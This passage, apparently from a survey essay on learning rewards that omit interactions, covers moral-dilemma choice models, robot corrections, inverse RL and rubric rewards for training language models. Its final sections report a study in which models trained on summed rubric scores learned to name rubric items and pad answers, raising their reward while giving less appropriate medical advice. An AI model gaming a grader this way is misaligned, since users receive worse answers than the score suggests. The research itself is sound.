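Agrawal and colleagues' basic model is additive. It assigns a value to each type of character, such as a girl, a doctor or a dog, and adds up the values in each group. It subtracts a penalty if saving the group requires the car to swerve and another if the group is crossing illegally. It then assumes Boltzmann choice between the two groups based on their totals. They also trained a neural network, which could represent any interaction, on the same information.

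On decisions that neither had seen, the additive model was right 75.6% of the time and the network 76.8%, a difference of 12 correct predictions per thousand. Someone who knew the majority's answer to every dilemma in advance, and always predicted it, would have been right 80.4% of the time.

But in some dilemmas the additive model got the majority's choice wrong. In one kind, the car will kill a person who is crossing illegally unless it swerves and kills an animal that is crossing legally. In one example, the additive model predicted that 70% would let the person die. Only 30% of the 2,541 respondents did, and the network predicted 27%. The additive model failed because its penalties for swerving and illegal crossing together outweighed the difference in value between a person and an animal. Most participants apparently gave the person priority whatever the penalties. An agent that optimized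 the additive model would kill the person, against the wishes of 70% of respondents.

Agrawal and colleagues then improved the additive model in steps, each time looking for the dilemmas where its predictions differed most from the network's. First they added features that compare the two groups, such as "humans against animals" and "young against old", which raised the accuracy to 76.4%. Then they added combinations of two or three of these features, such as a car heading toward humans who are crossing illegally, with animals on the other side. This raised the accuracy to 76.8%, the same as the network's. Even the first set of features goes beyond a sum over characters, because each feature depends on who is in both groups.

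The researchers used the network as a guide because the largest disagreements between a model's predictions and the data often came from errors in the data. In the most extreme case, over 99% of 649 participants appeared to have chosen to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats, but only 11 to 26% made that choice in 44 similar dilemmas. Adding an interaction to explain this result would have meant modelling noise.

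A flexible model can also fit spurious patterns, so Agrawal and colleagues tested three of their findings in new, preregistered experiments on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. In the clearest test of additivity, participants chose whether to save a child or an old person, or chose between the same two people with an adult added to each side. In an additive model, the extra adults cancel out. But when the child's side was crossing illegally, participants were less willing to save it if it included an adult, and the difference was significant in three of four comparisons. When that side was crossing legally or there was no signal, the difference was not significant in seven of eight comparisons.

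Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children for crossing illegally but hold adults responsible. Inattention is a less likely explanation, because confusion about the larger groups should have changed participants' answers for both legal and illegal crossings.

The other two experiments are weaker evidence of an interaction in people's values. In one, participants choosing between a human and a dog saved criminals less often than other humans. An additive model could represent this by giving criminals a lower value, although a lower value alone did not fit the original data. In the other, when there was no crossing signal, participants treated a large person or a man in the car's path almost like someone crossing illegally, but did not treat an athlete or a woman that way. This may reflect what participants assumed about an ambiguous scene as much as what they value.

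### What people say about their own rules

Choices don't show people's reasons, so researchers have also asked people to explain them. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should receive a donated kidney. Each participant explained which features of a patient matter, then chose between two patients in each of three comparisons. Ten of the 20 described thresholds or other non-linear uses of a feature.

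Many of these rules are compatible with an additive model. Three participants cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Others counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, when they thought the risk of death became serious. An additive model can represent each of these two rules as a step function of a single feature.

Other rules do involve interactions. Two participants said that child dependents matter only when the patient or the children are young. A third gave waiting time more weight in one comparison than in another because the two patients in the first were otherwise more alike.

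A few decision rules do not fit any reward function. One participant looked first at the years of life a patient would gain and considered dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means within three years. Patient A would gain 20 years and has no dependents, B would gain 17 and has one, and C would gain 14 and has two. Under this rule, the participant would choose B over A and C over B, because the years are close and the chosen patient has more dependents. But they would choose A over C, because a six-year difference is not close. No function can assign values to the three patients that match these choices, so adding interaction terms would not help. The participant may have been using a shortcut that does not fully reflect what they value.

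The interviews also offer some support for additive models. When Keswani and colleagues showed participants five descriptions of decision strategies, many chose "assign weights to features and add them up" as the closest to their own, though they could say only which weights were larger. Some had counted points for each patient. Four participants changed their opinions during the interview and six were unsure of their judgments, so an apparent interaction in a model fitted to their answers might reflect hesitation instead.

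The study had only 20 participants and no fitted model, so it can show that people describe non-additive rules, but not how common such rules are or how much accuracy an additive model would lose. In an earlier simulation study, Keswani and colleagues gave artificial agents rules with interactions, which lets a researcher measure a learner's errors against a known answer.

### Why linear models predict judgments so well

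Psychologists have known for decades that people's descriptions of their own rules are a poor guide to which model will predict their judgments. *Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes and Corrigan, 1974) argued that linear models predict human judgments well even when people report using rules with cut-offs. One reason is that in most of these tasks a higher score on a feature is better, or at least no worse, whatever the other scores are. Another is that noise in the scores and the judgments hides the finer details of the rule.

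As an extreme example of the first reason, suppose a reviewer scores papers from 1 to 5 on soundness and presentation, and her overall rating is always the lower of the two scores. The lower score equals the average of the two minus half the gap between them. If all scores are equally likely and the two criteria are unrelated, a linear model explains about 74% of the variance in her ratings. In practice, good papers tend to be good in several ways, which improves the fit. If the two scores are equal for 80% of papers and unrelated for the rest, a linear model explains about 91%. An observer would conclude that she roughly averages the scores, even though she always uses the lower one.

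The same model leads to poor decisions about how to revise a paper. Suppose a draft scores 1 on both criteria and the author has six hours to improve it. Raising presentation by one point takes one hour, and raising soundness by one point takes two. The linear model gives the criteria equal weight, so an agent that maximizes it raises presentation to 5 and soundness to 2. The reviewer would rate that paper 2. Raising both scores to 3 would also take six hours, and she would rate that paper 3.

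Dawes and Corrigan's finding concerns ordinary cases. As with the camping kits, a good fit on those cases is little evidence of a good fit on the unusual papers that an optimizing agent may produce.

A flexible model does not automatically solve this problem. When a combination of scores never occurs in the training data, Kitch and Shah's algorithm usually takes the midpoint between the lowest and highest ratings that the non-decreasing rule allows. That is a sensible guess, but it doesn't show how people would judge such a paper.

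### Values that people state for bundles

In some markets, participants can report interaction terms directly. The Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania assigns courses to its business students with Course Match, a large-scale method for allocating combinations of items (Budish, Cachon and colleagues, *Course Match*, 2017). Students give each course a value and can add an adjustment, positive or negative, for taking two particular courses together.

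Suppose a student values a finance course at 60, an accounting course at 50 and the two together at 140. She would report an adjustment of 30, the same number that the four-outcome test for an interaction gives (140 − 60 − 50 + 0 = 30). The system therefore gets the interaction directly from the student, while researchers elsewhere have to infer it from noisy ratings. It still can't represent every interaction. If three courses are worth something only when a student takes all three, every single value and pairwise adjustment is zero, so the system values the three together at zero.

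Budish and Kessler tested this way of reporting with Wharton students before the school adopted it. They compared the students' reports with their choices between whole schedules, and found the reports accurate enough for the new system to outperform the old one. But reporting mistakes reduced the benefits, and students found it harder to state how strongly they preferred a course than which course they preferred. Students also made little use of the adjustments. Perhaps most courses are close to independent in value, but students may also not have thought of the relevant pairs or found it hard to put a number on them. The absence of an adjustment is therefore weak evidence that two courses don't interact.

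In spectrum auctions, where governments sell licences to use radio frequencies, a bidder can lose money by ignoring how licences affect each other's value. Suppose an auction separately sells licences for two neighbouring regions, and a phone company wants both. Together they are worth $100 million to the company, because it could run a single network across both regions, but either alone is worth only $20 million.

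If the company bids as though each licence were worth $50 million, it might win the first at $45 million and then lose the second to a rival who bids $60 million. It would then have paid $45 million for a licence worth $20 million. Auction theorists call this the exposure problem. The company could instead keep bidding for the second licence, which is now worth another $80 million to it. If it wins at $70 million, it has paid $115 million for a pair worth $100 million, a loss of $15 million instead of $25 million.

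The company can avoid this risk by bidding no more than 20 for each licence. But if two local firms value the licences at 30 each, they will win both, even though the pair is worth 100 to the company and only 60 in total to them. Giving each licence a separate value can't protect the company from both mistakes, but a single bid for the pair would, if the auction allowed it.

These figures are invented, so they show how a loss arises, not how large losses are in practice. Real bids might not reveal the interaction. A company that stops at 20 for each licence may see no extra value in holding both, or it may want the pair strongly but fear winning only one. In either case, an additive learner watching its bids would value each licence at 20 and the pair at 40.

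## Simulated learners whose models lack the right terms

Researchers can use real ratings and choices to test whether one model predicts better than another, but not to measure how far either is from what people value. In a simulation, they set the true reward themselves, so they can measure a learner's errors directly. But they also choose how strong the interactions are, so the errors may be larger or smaller in practice.

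### Learning from chosen questions

Keswani and colleagues simulated people who compare two options at a time. In the basic version, each option had 3 to 15 features, each with a value from 1 to 10. The learner asked 5 to 50 questions and always fitted a linear model. The researchers measured the fraction of 1,000 new comparisons that the model predicted correctly, averaged over 50 simulated people.

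They compared three ways of choosing the questions. The simplest was to ask about random pairs. The other two were forms of active learning, in which each question depends on earlier answers. One asks about the pair whose options the current model scores most nearly equal. The other, a Bayesian method, keeps a probability distribution over possible models and asks the question expected to reduce uncertainty most. When the simulated people had stable linear values and answered without error, both active methods beat random questions in every case.

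Accuracy fell as people's values contained more interactions, such as giving dependents more weight when a patient is young. When there were far fewer interactions than features, the active methods could still beat random questions after 30 comparisons. But when the person's values differed greatly from the linear model, all three methods performed about equally well. In another test, people followed a small decision tree, a set of if-then rules with conditions such as "if the patient is over 50". With few features, the active methods did no better than random questions and sometimes worse.

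One reason is that a linear learner can't identify the questions that would reveal an interaction. Suppose an active learner asks the hiker to choose between a stove and a torch. The hiker chooses the stove if each comes with a gas canister, but the torch if each comes with a battery. The linear learner uses only the differences between the two options, so the canister cancels out in the first question and the battery in the second. It therefore treats the two questions as the same, and once it can confidently predict the answer to the first, it is unlikely to ask the second.

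Active learning can also make a missing interaction more disruptive. A learner that seeks near-ties picks pairs whose separate features almost balance. Even a small interaction can decide the answer in such pairs, and the learner then adjusts its weights to fit an answer that had little to do with them.

The learner's choice of questions also affects which wrong model it ends up with. Suppose a dependent is worth three years of waiting for a young patient but one year for an old patient. In each comparison, both patients are young or both are old. One has an extra dependent, and the other has waited up to four years longer, with all differences in waiting time equally likely. If 80% of comparisons involve old patients, the best single weight on a dependent is one year, which predicts 90% of choices correctly. A learner that asked mostly about young patients would settle on three years and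 predict only 60% of the same choices correctly. If the model had the right form, either set of questions would eventually lead to the right weights.

Keswani and colleagues suggest including interactions by default, with a penalty that removes those the data do not support. But 15 features form 105 pairs, so a model with every feature and pair has 120 weights to estimate from at most 50 either-or answers. Choosing good questions efficiently for such a large hypothesis space remains an open problem.

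The simulations measure how often the learner predicts a choice correctly and how far its weights are from the true ones, but no agent optimizes the learned model. The simulated interactions may be stronger than those in real moral judgments. The product of two features that range from 1 to 10 can reach 100, so one interaction could outweigh several separate features.

### When the best options trade off

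A model that predicts most comparisons correctly can still choose badly among the best available options. The reviewer described earlier scores papers from 1 to 5 on soundness and presentation, and her overall rating is the lower of the two scores. How well a linear model predicts her ratings depends on how the two scores are related.

| Relation between the two scores | Correlation | Variance explained by a linear model |
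|---|---|---|
| Equal for 80% of papers, unrelated for the rest | 0.8 | 91% |
| Unrelated | 0 | 74% |
| Add up to 6 for half of papers, unrelated for the rest | −0.5 | 50% |
| Add up to 6 for 80% of papers, unrelated for the rest | −0.8 | 27% |
| Always add up to 6 | −1 | 0% |

A linear model can represent the total of the two scores but not the size of the gap between them, which is the same for scores of 5 and 1 as for 1 and 5. When every paper has the same total, only the gap varies, so the linear model explains nothing.

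Optimization tends to produce this situation. Suppose an author has time to reach any combination of scores that adds up to 6 or less. Ten of the fifteen possible combinations leave room to improve one score without lowering the other. An agent that values both scores discards those ten and chooses among the five that add up to exactly 6, where the two scores have a correlation of −1. If it gives soundness a weight of 0.51 and presentation 0.49, it picks a 5 for soundness and a 1 for presentation. The reviewer rates that paper 1, but would have rated a paper with two 3s as 3.

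Cut-off rules lead to the same problem. If the reviewer accepts a paper when both scores are at least 3, a weighted sum with a pass mark can match her decisions on 23 of the 25 possible score combinations. Among the five combinations that add up to 6, she would accept only two 3s, but no weighted sum ranks that paper above both the one with 1 and 5 and the one with 5 and 1. The good linear fits that Dawes and Corrigan described therefore depend partly on options that an optimizer would discard.

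An additive model with curves can fit these five papers perfectly by ignoring presentation and assigning values of 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 to soundness scores of 1 through 5. If the author later has time to bring the two scores to a total of 8, this model scores a soundness of 3 and a presentation of 5 highest, but the reviewer rates that paper 3. The reviewer would have given a 4 to a paper with 4s on both.

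### A reward that requires two conditions

Objectworld, a standard test for inverse reinforcement learning, measures what happens when an agent optimizes the learned reward. It comes from a 2011 paper by Levine, Popović and Koltun, who replaced the linear reward with a Gaussian process, a more flexible statistical model. In 2015, Wulfmeier and colleagues used a neural network in place of the Gaussian process. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rusu, Praturu and colleagues, 2026) provides a newer comparison.

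In their version, coloured objects lie scattered over a grid. A cell's reward is +1 if it is within three cells of an object of the first colour and within two cells of an object of the second, −1 if only the first condition holds, and 0 otherwise. Other colours do not affect the reward. The learner observes an expert moving around the grid and knows the distance from each cell to the nearest object of each colour.

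The four-outcome test for an interaction gives 1 − (−1) − 0 + 0 = 2. No additive function of "near the first colour" and "near the second colour" can rank the cells correctly, because the first colour is good when the second is nearby and bad otherwise. An additive model can only score the first colour as good everywhere, bad everywhere or irrelevant.

Rusu and colleagues compared the regret of agents that optimized five different reward models. One was linear and one was a neural network. The other three set the reward at −½d², where d is the distance between a cell's features φ and a learned point θ. With ordinary Euclidean distance, this reward is

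−½[(φ1 − θ1)² + (φ2 − θ2)² + ... + (φn − θn)²],

which is additive, with a curve for each feature. The remaining two models used hyperbolic distance, which describes a curved space. In the simplest case it is

d = arcosh(√(1 + |φ|²) × √(1 + |θ|²) − φ·θ).

All the features appear together under the first square root, so the effect of one generally depends on the others.

On a 32-by-32 grid with 50 objects, both hyperbolic models lost less value than the linear, Euclidean and neural network models. They also did better when the researchers moved the objects to new positions without retraining the models. They stayed ahead as the number of objects rose from 8 to 50.

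This is some evidence that interactions matter, but the models differ in other ways too. A linear function of distance can't represent a reward that changes abruptly at three cells, so the linear model would do badly even without an interaction. The Euclidean model's curves all have the same fixed shape. The neural network can represent the two conditions together, but it lost more value than the hyperbolic models, whose rewards have only a single smooth peak. A learner that can represent an interaction may not learn it from a limited number of demonstrations.

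### Testing a learned reward for additivity

Rusu and colleagues also describe a test that anyone can apply to a learned reward, as long as they can compute the reward for chosen feature values:

1. Pick two features and hold all the others at their median values.
2. Compute the reward for a grid of values of the two features.
3. Compute the average of the whole grid, of each row and of each column.
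4. For each cell, predict the reward as its row average plus its column average minus the overall average.
5. Subtract the prediction from the actual reward. The difference is called the residual.

The prediction in step 4 is the best additive approximation to the grid, so the residuals are zero everywhere if the two features contribute separately. Suppose a reward function values each pair of shoes at 9 and unmatched shoes at nothing. For up to two shoes of each kind, the rewards are:

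| | No right shoe | One right shoe | Two right shoes | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No left shoe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One left shoe | 0 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Two left shoes | 0 | 9 | 18 | 9 |

The column averages are also 0, 6 and 9, and the overall average is 5. For two left shoes and no right shoe, the additive prediction is 9 + 0 − 5 = 4, so the residual is −4. The full set of residuals is:

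| | No right shoe | One right shoe | Two right shoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No left shoe | 5 | −1 | −4 |
| One left shoe | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Two left shoes | −4 | −1 | 5 |

The additive approximation is too high for unmatched shoes and too low for two complete pairs. The squared residuals add up to 90, and the squared differences between the rewards and their average add up to 342, so about 26% of the variation is not additive.

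Rusu and colleagues summarize each pair of features in one number by applying the four-outcome test at a low and a high value of each feature, 0.1 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is quicker but can miss an interaction. For example, if a dish is good only with moderate amounts of both salt and lemon, all four corners of the grid are equally bad and the test gives zero. The residuals in the middle of the grid would reveal the interaction.

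The researchers applied both versions to a reward learned from visitors' movements in a ceramics gallery at the Los Angeles County Museum of Art. The features were the visitor's position and distance to each of 13 exhibits. They used 18 of the 26 recorded paths for training. Only the hyperbolic models showed clear residuals. The neural network's reward was close to additive, although its 1,601 parameters would have allowed interactions. The hyperbolic models had 15 parameters, and one of them predicted the paths best, though the final test used only four paths.

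A non-zero residual is a property of the learned reward and may not reflect the visitors' values, because a hyperbolic model's formula almost always produces some interaction. Rusu and colleagues therefore checked whether the interactions matched a separate pattern in the data. For each pair of exhibits, they measured whether visitors who came close to one also tended to come close to the other. In the best-performing model, this measure correlated with the fitted interaction at 0.52. The correlation remained significant when they accounted for the 78 pairs coming from only 13 exhibits (p = 0.0026), and also when they controlled for the distance between exhibits.

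This suggests that the fitted interactions reflect something in visitors' behaviour, though not necessarily an interaction in anyone's values. If some visitors like vases and others like plates, people who approach one vase will tend to approach another, even if each person values every exhibit separately. The linear and Euclidean models showed no such correlation, but their interactions are zero apart from rounding error, so they couldn't have shown a meaningful one.

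The grid can also include impossible situations. A visitor can't stand next to two exhibits at opposite ends of a room, but the test still computes a reward for that case. Someone using the test to judge whether a reward is safe to optimize should look first at combinations an agent could bring about.

### Robots that detect a poor fit

The residual test requires a finished reward function, but a robot learning from a person can also check during learning whether any reward function in its hypothesis space explains what the person is doing. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes a robot arm away from her body. The robot's reward model includes the arm's distance to the table but not its distance to the person. Because the push also happens to lower the arm, a standard learner infers that she wants it closer to the table.

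Their method compares the person's push with the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. If the person had wanted the arm closer to the table, the easiest way would have been to push it straight down. A sideways push that lowers the arm only slightly is an inefficient way to do that, so she probably wanted something else. The robot's confidence in its explanation is

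β = k / [2 × (|u|² − |u*|²)],

where u is the actual push, u* is the smallest sufficient push and k is the number of values that describe a push. For an arm with seven joints, k is 7. If |u|² is 10 and |u*|² is 9.5, the confidence is 7. If |u*|² is only 3, the confidence falls to 0.5.

This β is the same as in Boltzmann choice. Most learners fix it in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it from each correction and use it to calculate the probability that the robot's features explain the correction. The robot then changes its weights in proportion to that probability, so it hardly learns from a correction when the probability is near zero.

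In an experiment with 12 people, estimated confidence was significantly higher when the robot's model included the feature the person was trying to correct. A follow-up, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), tested the effect on learning with another 12 people, who corrected a robot arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. When the robot's model lacked the relevant feature, the robot's movements ended up significantly closer to the desired ones with the new method than with a fixed β. When the model had the feature, the two methods did not differ significantly.

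Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method, but they didn't rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. The method keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson, but it can't teach the robot about a feature missing from its model.

Bobu and colleagues then applied the idea to complete demonstrations, in which people guided the arm as it moved a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's model had three features: efficiency, distance to the table and distance to a laptop. They calculated how well 19 combinations of weights explained each demonstration at nine levels of β, from 0.01 to 100. Of the 12 demonstrations in which people tried to avoid the laptop, 10 led to high confidence in the right weights. When people tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a goal the model had no feature for, confidence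 was low for every combination.

The method failed when the person was in a different position, where some paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop. Given such a path, the robot was highly confident that the person cared about the laptop. Its confidence was low for other participants, whose paths avoided their bodies but not the laptop. When the researchers combined all 12 demonstrations, overall confidence stayed low, though the laptop was still the slightly favored explanation. A correlated feature can therefore hide an error until someone provides a demonstration in which one feature changes without the other.

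The opposite mistake also occurred when a single demonstration gave no clear answer even though the robot's model included the right feature. People trying to keep the cup close to the table lowered it gradually, whereas the model predicted that they would lower it at once. With all 12 demonstrations, the robot identified the correct weights. Bobu and colleagues note that their method can't distinguish low confidence caused by a wrong hypothesis space from low confidence caused by a wrong behavioural model.

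All these experiments concern missing features, and a missing interaction may be harder to detect. In the four-option shoe example, where a pair is worth 10 and a single shoe is worth nothing, the best additive fit gives each shoe a weight of about 9.3. Bobu and colleagues scale the weight vector to length 1 and use β for its original length, so β here is √(9.3² + 9.3²), or about 13.2. If the person really valued each shoe separately at 5, β would be only about 7.1. The robot would therefore be more confident in the additive model when it is wrong than when it is right.

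The two shoes play the same role as the person and the laptop in the failed demonstration. The person almost always takes both, so "wants each shoe" and "wants a pair" predict nearly the same choices. The robot's confidence would fall if it also saw the person turn down single shoes. Bobu and colleagues similarly argue that flexible models need many varied demonstrations before it becomes clear that no hypothesis explains them all.

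### Asking about particular features

A robot could also ask for the demonstrations it needs. *Robots That Know What to Ask* addresses a related problem where the reward model includes the right feature but the demonstrations say little about it. Someone concentrating on keeping a coffee cup upright may carry it past a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't paying attention to it.

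The proposed method first measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. Features that people control carefully should vary less than those they ignore. Because features have different scales, the method compares each variance with those from simulated robots that either optimize or ignore the feature. A language model helps rule out features that are irrelevant to the task. The robot then names the features it is unsure how to handle, such as distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. In a simulation and in a user study with a real robot arm, the robot recovered the reward significantly better with these targeted questions than with random questions or additional unguided demonstrations.

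The method assumes a linear reward and a complete list of candidate features, so it would not find an interaction missing from the list. It could also mislead a learner about paired goods. If a household buys one pair of shoes on some trips and ten on others, the numbers of left and right shoes both vary widely, so the variance test would suggest that the household pays little attention to either.

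But the number of unmatched shoes is zero on every trip. If the designer had listed it as a feature, the test would show that the household controls it closely. It is hard to know which combinations to list, and listing them all is a problem because the method considers every possible set of neglected features. Six features give 64 such sets, and adding all 15 pairwise combinations raises the number to 2,097,152.

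## Language models trained on summed rewards

In the simulations, a learner had to infer the reward from behaviour. Developers of language models often write the reward themselves, as a sum of scores for different aspects of an answer, and train the model to raise the total. This sum can also leave out interactions between those aspects, and training usually applies much more optimization pressure than picking the best of a few answers.

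### From a rubric to a reward

Reinforcement learning is easiest to apply to language models when a program can check the answers, as in mathematics or coding. For open-ended questions, such as a patient's description of symptoms, developers often use a rubric reward. Each question comes with a list of criteria, and a second language model, the judge, decides which of them an answer meets. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes two ways to turn the verdicts into one number. Explicit aggregation uses the normalized weighted sum

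R = (w1s1 + w2s2 + ... + wmsm) / (w1 + w2 + ... + wm),

where each s is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is the criterion's weight. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole list and gives a single overall score. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) separates weighting from aggregation: new weights change how much each criterion contributes, while a new aggregation changes how the scores combine.

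A weighted sum always lets an answer make up for failing one criterion by meeting others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the example of a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. Listing urgent warning signs has a weight of 10, describing whiplash or muscle strain has 7, and stating that the pain followed an accident has 8. An answer that leaves out the warning signs loses 4.3% of the maximum reward, but it gains 6.4% by mentioning whiplash and repeating what the patient said about the accident.

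Many developers train on such rewards with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm makes the answers with rewards above the group's average more likely. If every answer gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

### The same criteria with a different aggregation

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests how much aggregation matters by keeping the criteria fixed and changing how they are combined. In the main experiments, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small openly available model, on medical questions and measured its rubric coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. Rubric coverage is the score on criteria written for each specific question, similar to those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria, written by practising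 clinicians and not used in training, for whether the answer gets the main decision right for this user, for example whether it clearly tells someone to seek emergency care. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the answers on both measures.

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. In a repeat of the experiment, appropriateness had already fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 training steps. It fell similarly for the larger Qwen3-8B, from 62.5 to 29.5.

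One user in the benchmark wrote only "My baby has a fever." The model trained on the sum replied with 10,890 characters and met neither of the two physician criteria. One is that the emergency referral must not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care. The other is that the answer must either ask for the missing details or explain what to do in the likely scenarios.

The researchers then trained other versions of the 4B model. Each result is an average over three runs.

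| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
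| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |

The third version kept the exact wording of the criteria, but the judge gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. This conjunctive aggregation recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and the worst of its three runs scored higher than the best run with the weighted sum. ProRubric, the researchers' method, also rewrites each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves.

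Neither shorter answers nor better weights had the same effect. Halving the length limit cut the average answer by 42%, but appropriateness hardly changed. When the researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, set the weight of formatting and duplicate criteria to zero, and penalized needless tests, appropriateness was slightly lower than with the original weights.

They also added a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its original behaviour. A strong penalty raised the sum-trained model's appropriateness to 49.3, but coverage fell to 28.4, so the model had learned little. With the same penalty, ProRubric had the same coverage and scored 53.6 for appropriateness. Its lead of 4.3 points was below the 5-point minimum the researchers had set in advance. With a weaker penalty, it led by 11.1 points, above the required minimum of 10.

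Training the model to copy a published set of answers worked better than training it on any of the rewards. Appropriateness reached 66.3, above the original model's score, and coverage was about the same as with ProRubric. Each answer in the set had the highest rubric score of six samples. Choosing among six answers applies little optimization pressure, which may be why a similar kind of score did no visible harm. But the result also depends on the quality of the samples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of optimization pressure.

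### A fixed price for each criterion

The incentive follows from the formula. Let p_i be the probability that the model's answer meets criterion i, and W the total weight of all the criteria. The expected value of the weighted sum is then

(w1p1 + w2p2 + ... + wmpm) / W.

A small increase in p_i raises the expected reward by w_i/W times that increase, whatever the rest of the answer contains. If a correct decision about urgency and a reminder to drink water have equal weights, they contribute equally to the reward, but the reminder is much easier to learn.

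ProRubric sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task. For a medical question, these might be ruling out emergencies, planning tests and deciding where the patient should go for care. The weight W_k of a group is the sum of its members' weights. If the model meets each criterion independently of the others, the expected reward increases with p_i at the rate

(W_k / W) × (the product of the probabilities of all other criteria in the group).

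Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight, and the model makes the right decision about urgency 20% of the time and includes the water reminder 50% of the time. Under the weighted sum, always including the reminder adds 0.05 to the expected reward. If the two criteria form a group that earns its combined weight of 0.2 only when both are met, always including the reminder adds only 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.02, because the model usually gets the urgency decision wrong. Once the model always includes the reminder, making the right decision 70% of the time instead of 20% adds 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.10, compared with 0.05 under the sum. The product of the two criteria is an interaction term, like stove × gas in the camping kits.

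Large groups make learning harder. If a group has 30 criteria and the model meets each one 90% of the time, only about 4% of its answers meet all 30. In about 71% of sets of eight answers, none would get credit, so the model would learn nothing from those sets under GRPO. When the researchers put all of a rubric's criteria into one group, about two thirds of the sets got identical rewards. Appropriateness was 36.9, about the same as with ProRubric, but coverage fell to 33.5.

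Grouping also can't penalize a fault that no criterion mentions. ProRubric therefore ends each group's description with a failure clause, which names a condition, such as delaying urgent care, under which an answer gets no credit for that group. Removing most of these clauses lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5. The reward is still summed across groups, so an answer that fails one group can make up for it by doing well in another.

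### Editing answers before training

If the explanation is right, the incentive should be visible before any training. To test this, the researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how each edit changed the reward, which was scored from 0 to 100.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific rubric item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
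| Name only the general topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

An answer that drops the key advice but names one more item scores about 6 points higher under the weighted sum. Grouping removes the gain from naming an item, and ProRubric penalizes the needless test.

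But grouping barely penalizes the loss of the key advice. One likely reason is that the original model's answers already fail most groups, and a group that has failed can't lose more credit. The test therefore supports the claim that grouping removes the reward for an easy addition, but not the claim that it protects the most important part of the answer.

Grouping also still rewards long answers. Adding relevant medical content that the user hadn't asked for raised the weighted sum by 22.7 points, three times as much as naming an item did. In a further test on 35 medical prompts, appending more such content raised the weighted sum by 41.4 points and ProRubric's reward by 48.8. This fits the finding that models trained with ProRubric still write answers more than three times as long as the original model's.

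### Results outside medicine

The researchers also trained models on science questions, general dialogue and writing tasks. To compare the four domains, they used another measure of appropriateness, with the same four criteria in every domain. The criteria are whether an answer addresses the main request first, fits the user's situation, avoids unhelpful or repeated material, and separates claims it can support from uncertain ones.

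| Domain | Score before training | Change with weighted sum | Change with ProRubric | Gain in the sum from naming an item | Gain in the sum from added content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

Appropriateness falls the most in medicine, where naming an item also adds the most to the reward. Many science criteria require a specific derivation, and naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 cases. The researchers attribute the fall in appropriateness in science to longer answers with real but unnecessary content.

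Writing does not fit this account well. Added content raises the reward about as much in writing as in dialogue, but training makes writing more appropriate and dialogue less so. The researchers suggest that writing models may work new material into the text instead of appending it, but they leave the question open. The editing test therefore shows what a reward favours, but it isn't enough to predict whether training will make the answers worse.

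Whether the science and dialogue models got worse depends on how much weight completeness deserves. In blind comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the trained science model in 262 of 300 pairs. GPT-5.6-luna, a judge from another model family, chose the original in 151 pairs and the trained one in 15. In dialogue, both judges chose the trained model more often. Medicine was the only domain where both chose the original more often.

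The aggregation explanation is also weaker in science. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording, scoring them as a whole, and rewriting them one by one each recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. Science rubrics have about 7.5 criteria per question, some with negative weights, while rubrics in the other domains have 27 to 32 positively weighted criteria. With only four domains, the researchers can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric's form.

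ProRubric averaged slightly higher than the weighted sum across seven benchmarks, 46.9 against 45.6 for the 4B model. ProRubric did worse on ResearchQA, a test of scholarly questions that rewards broad coverage.

### How far the medical result can be trusted

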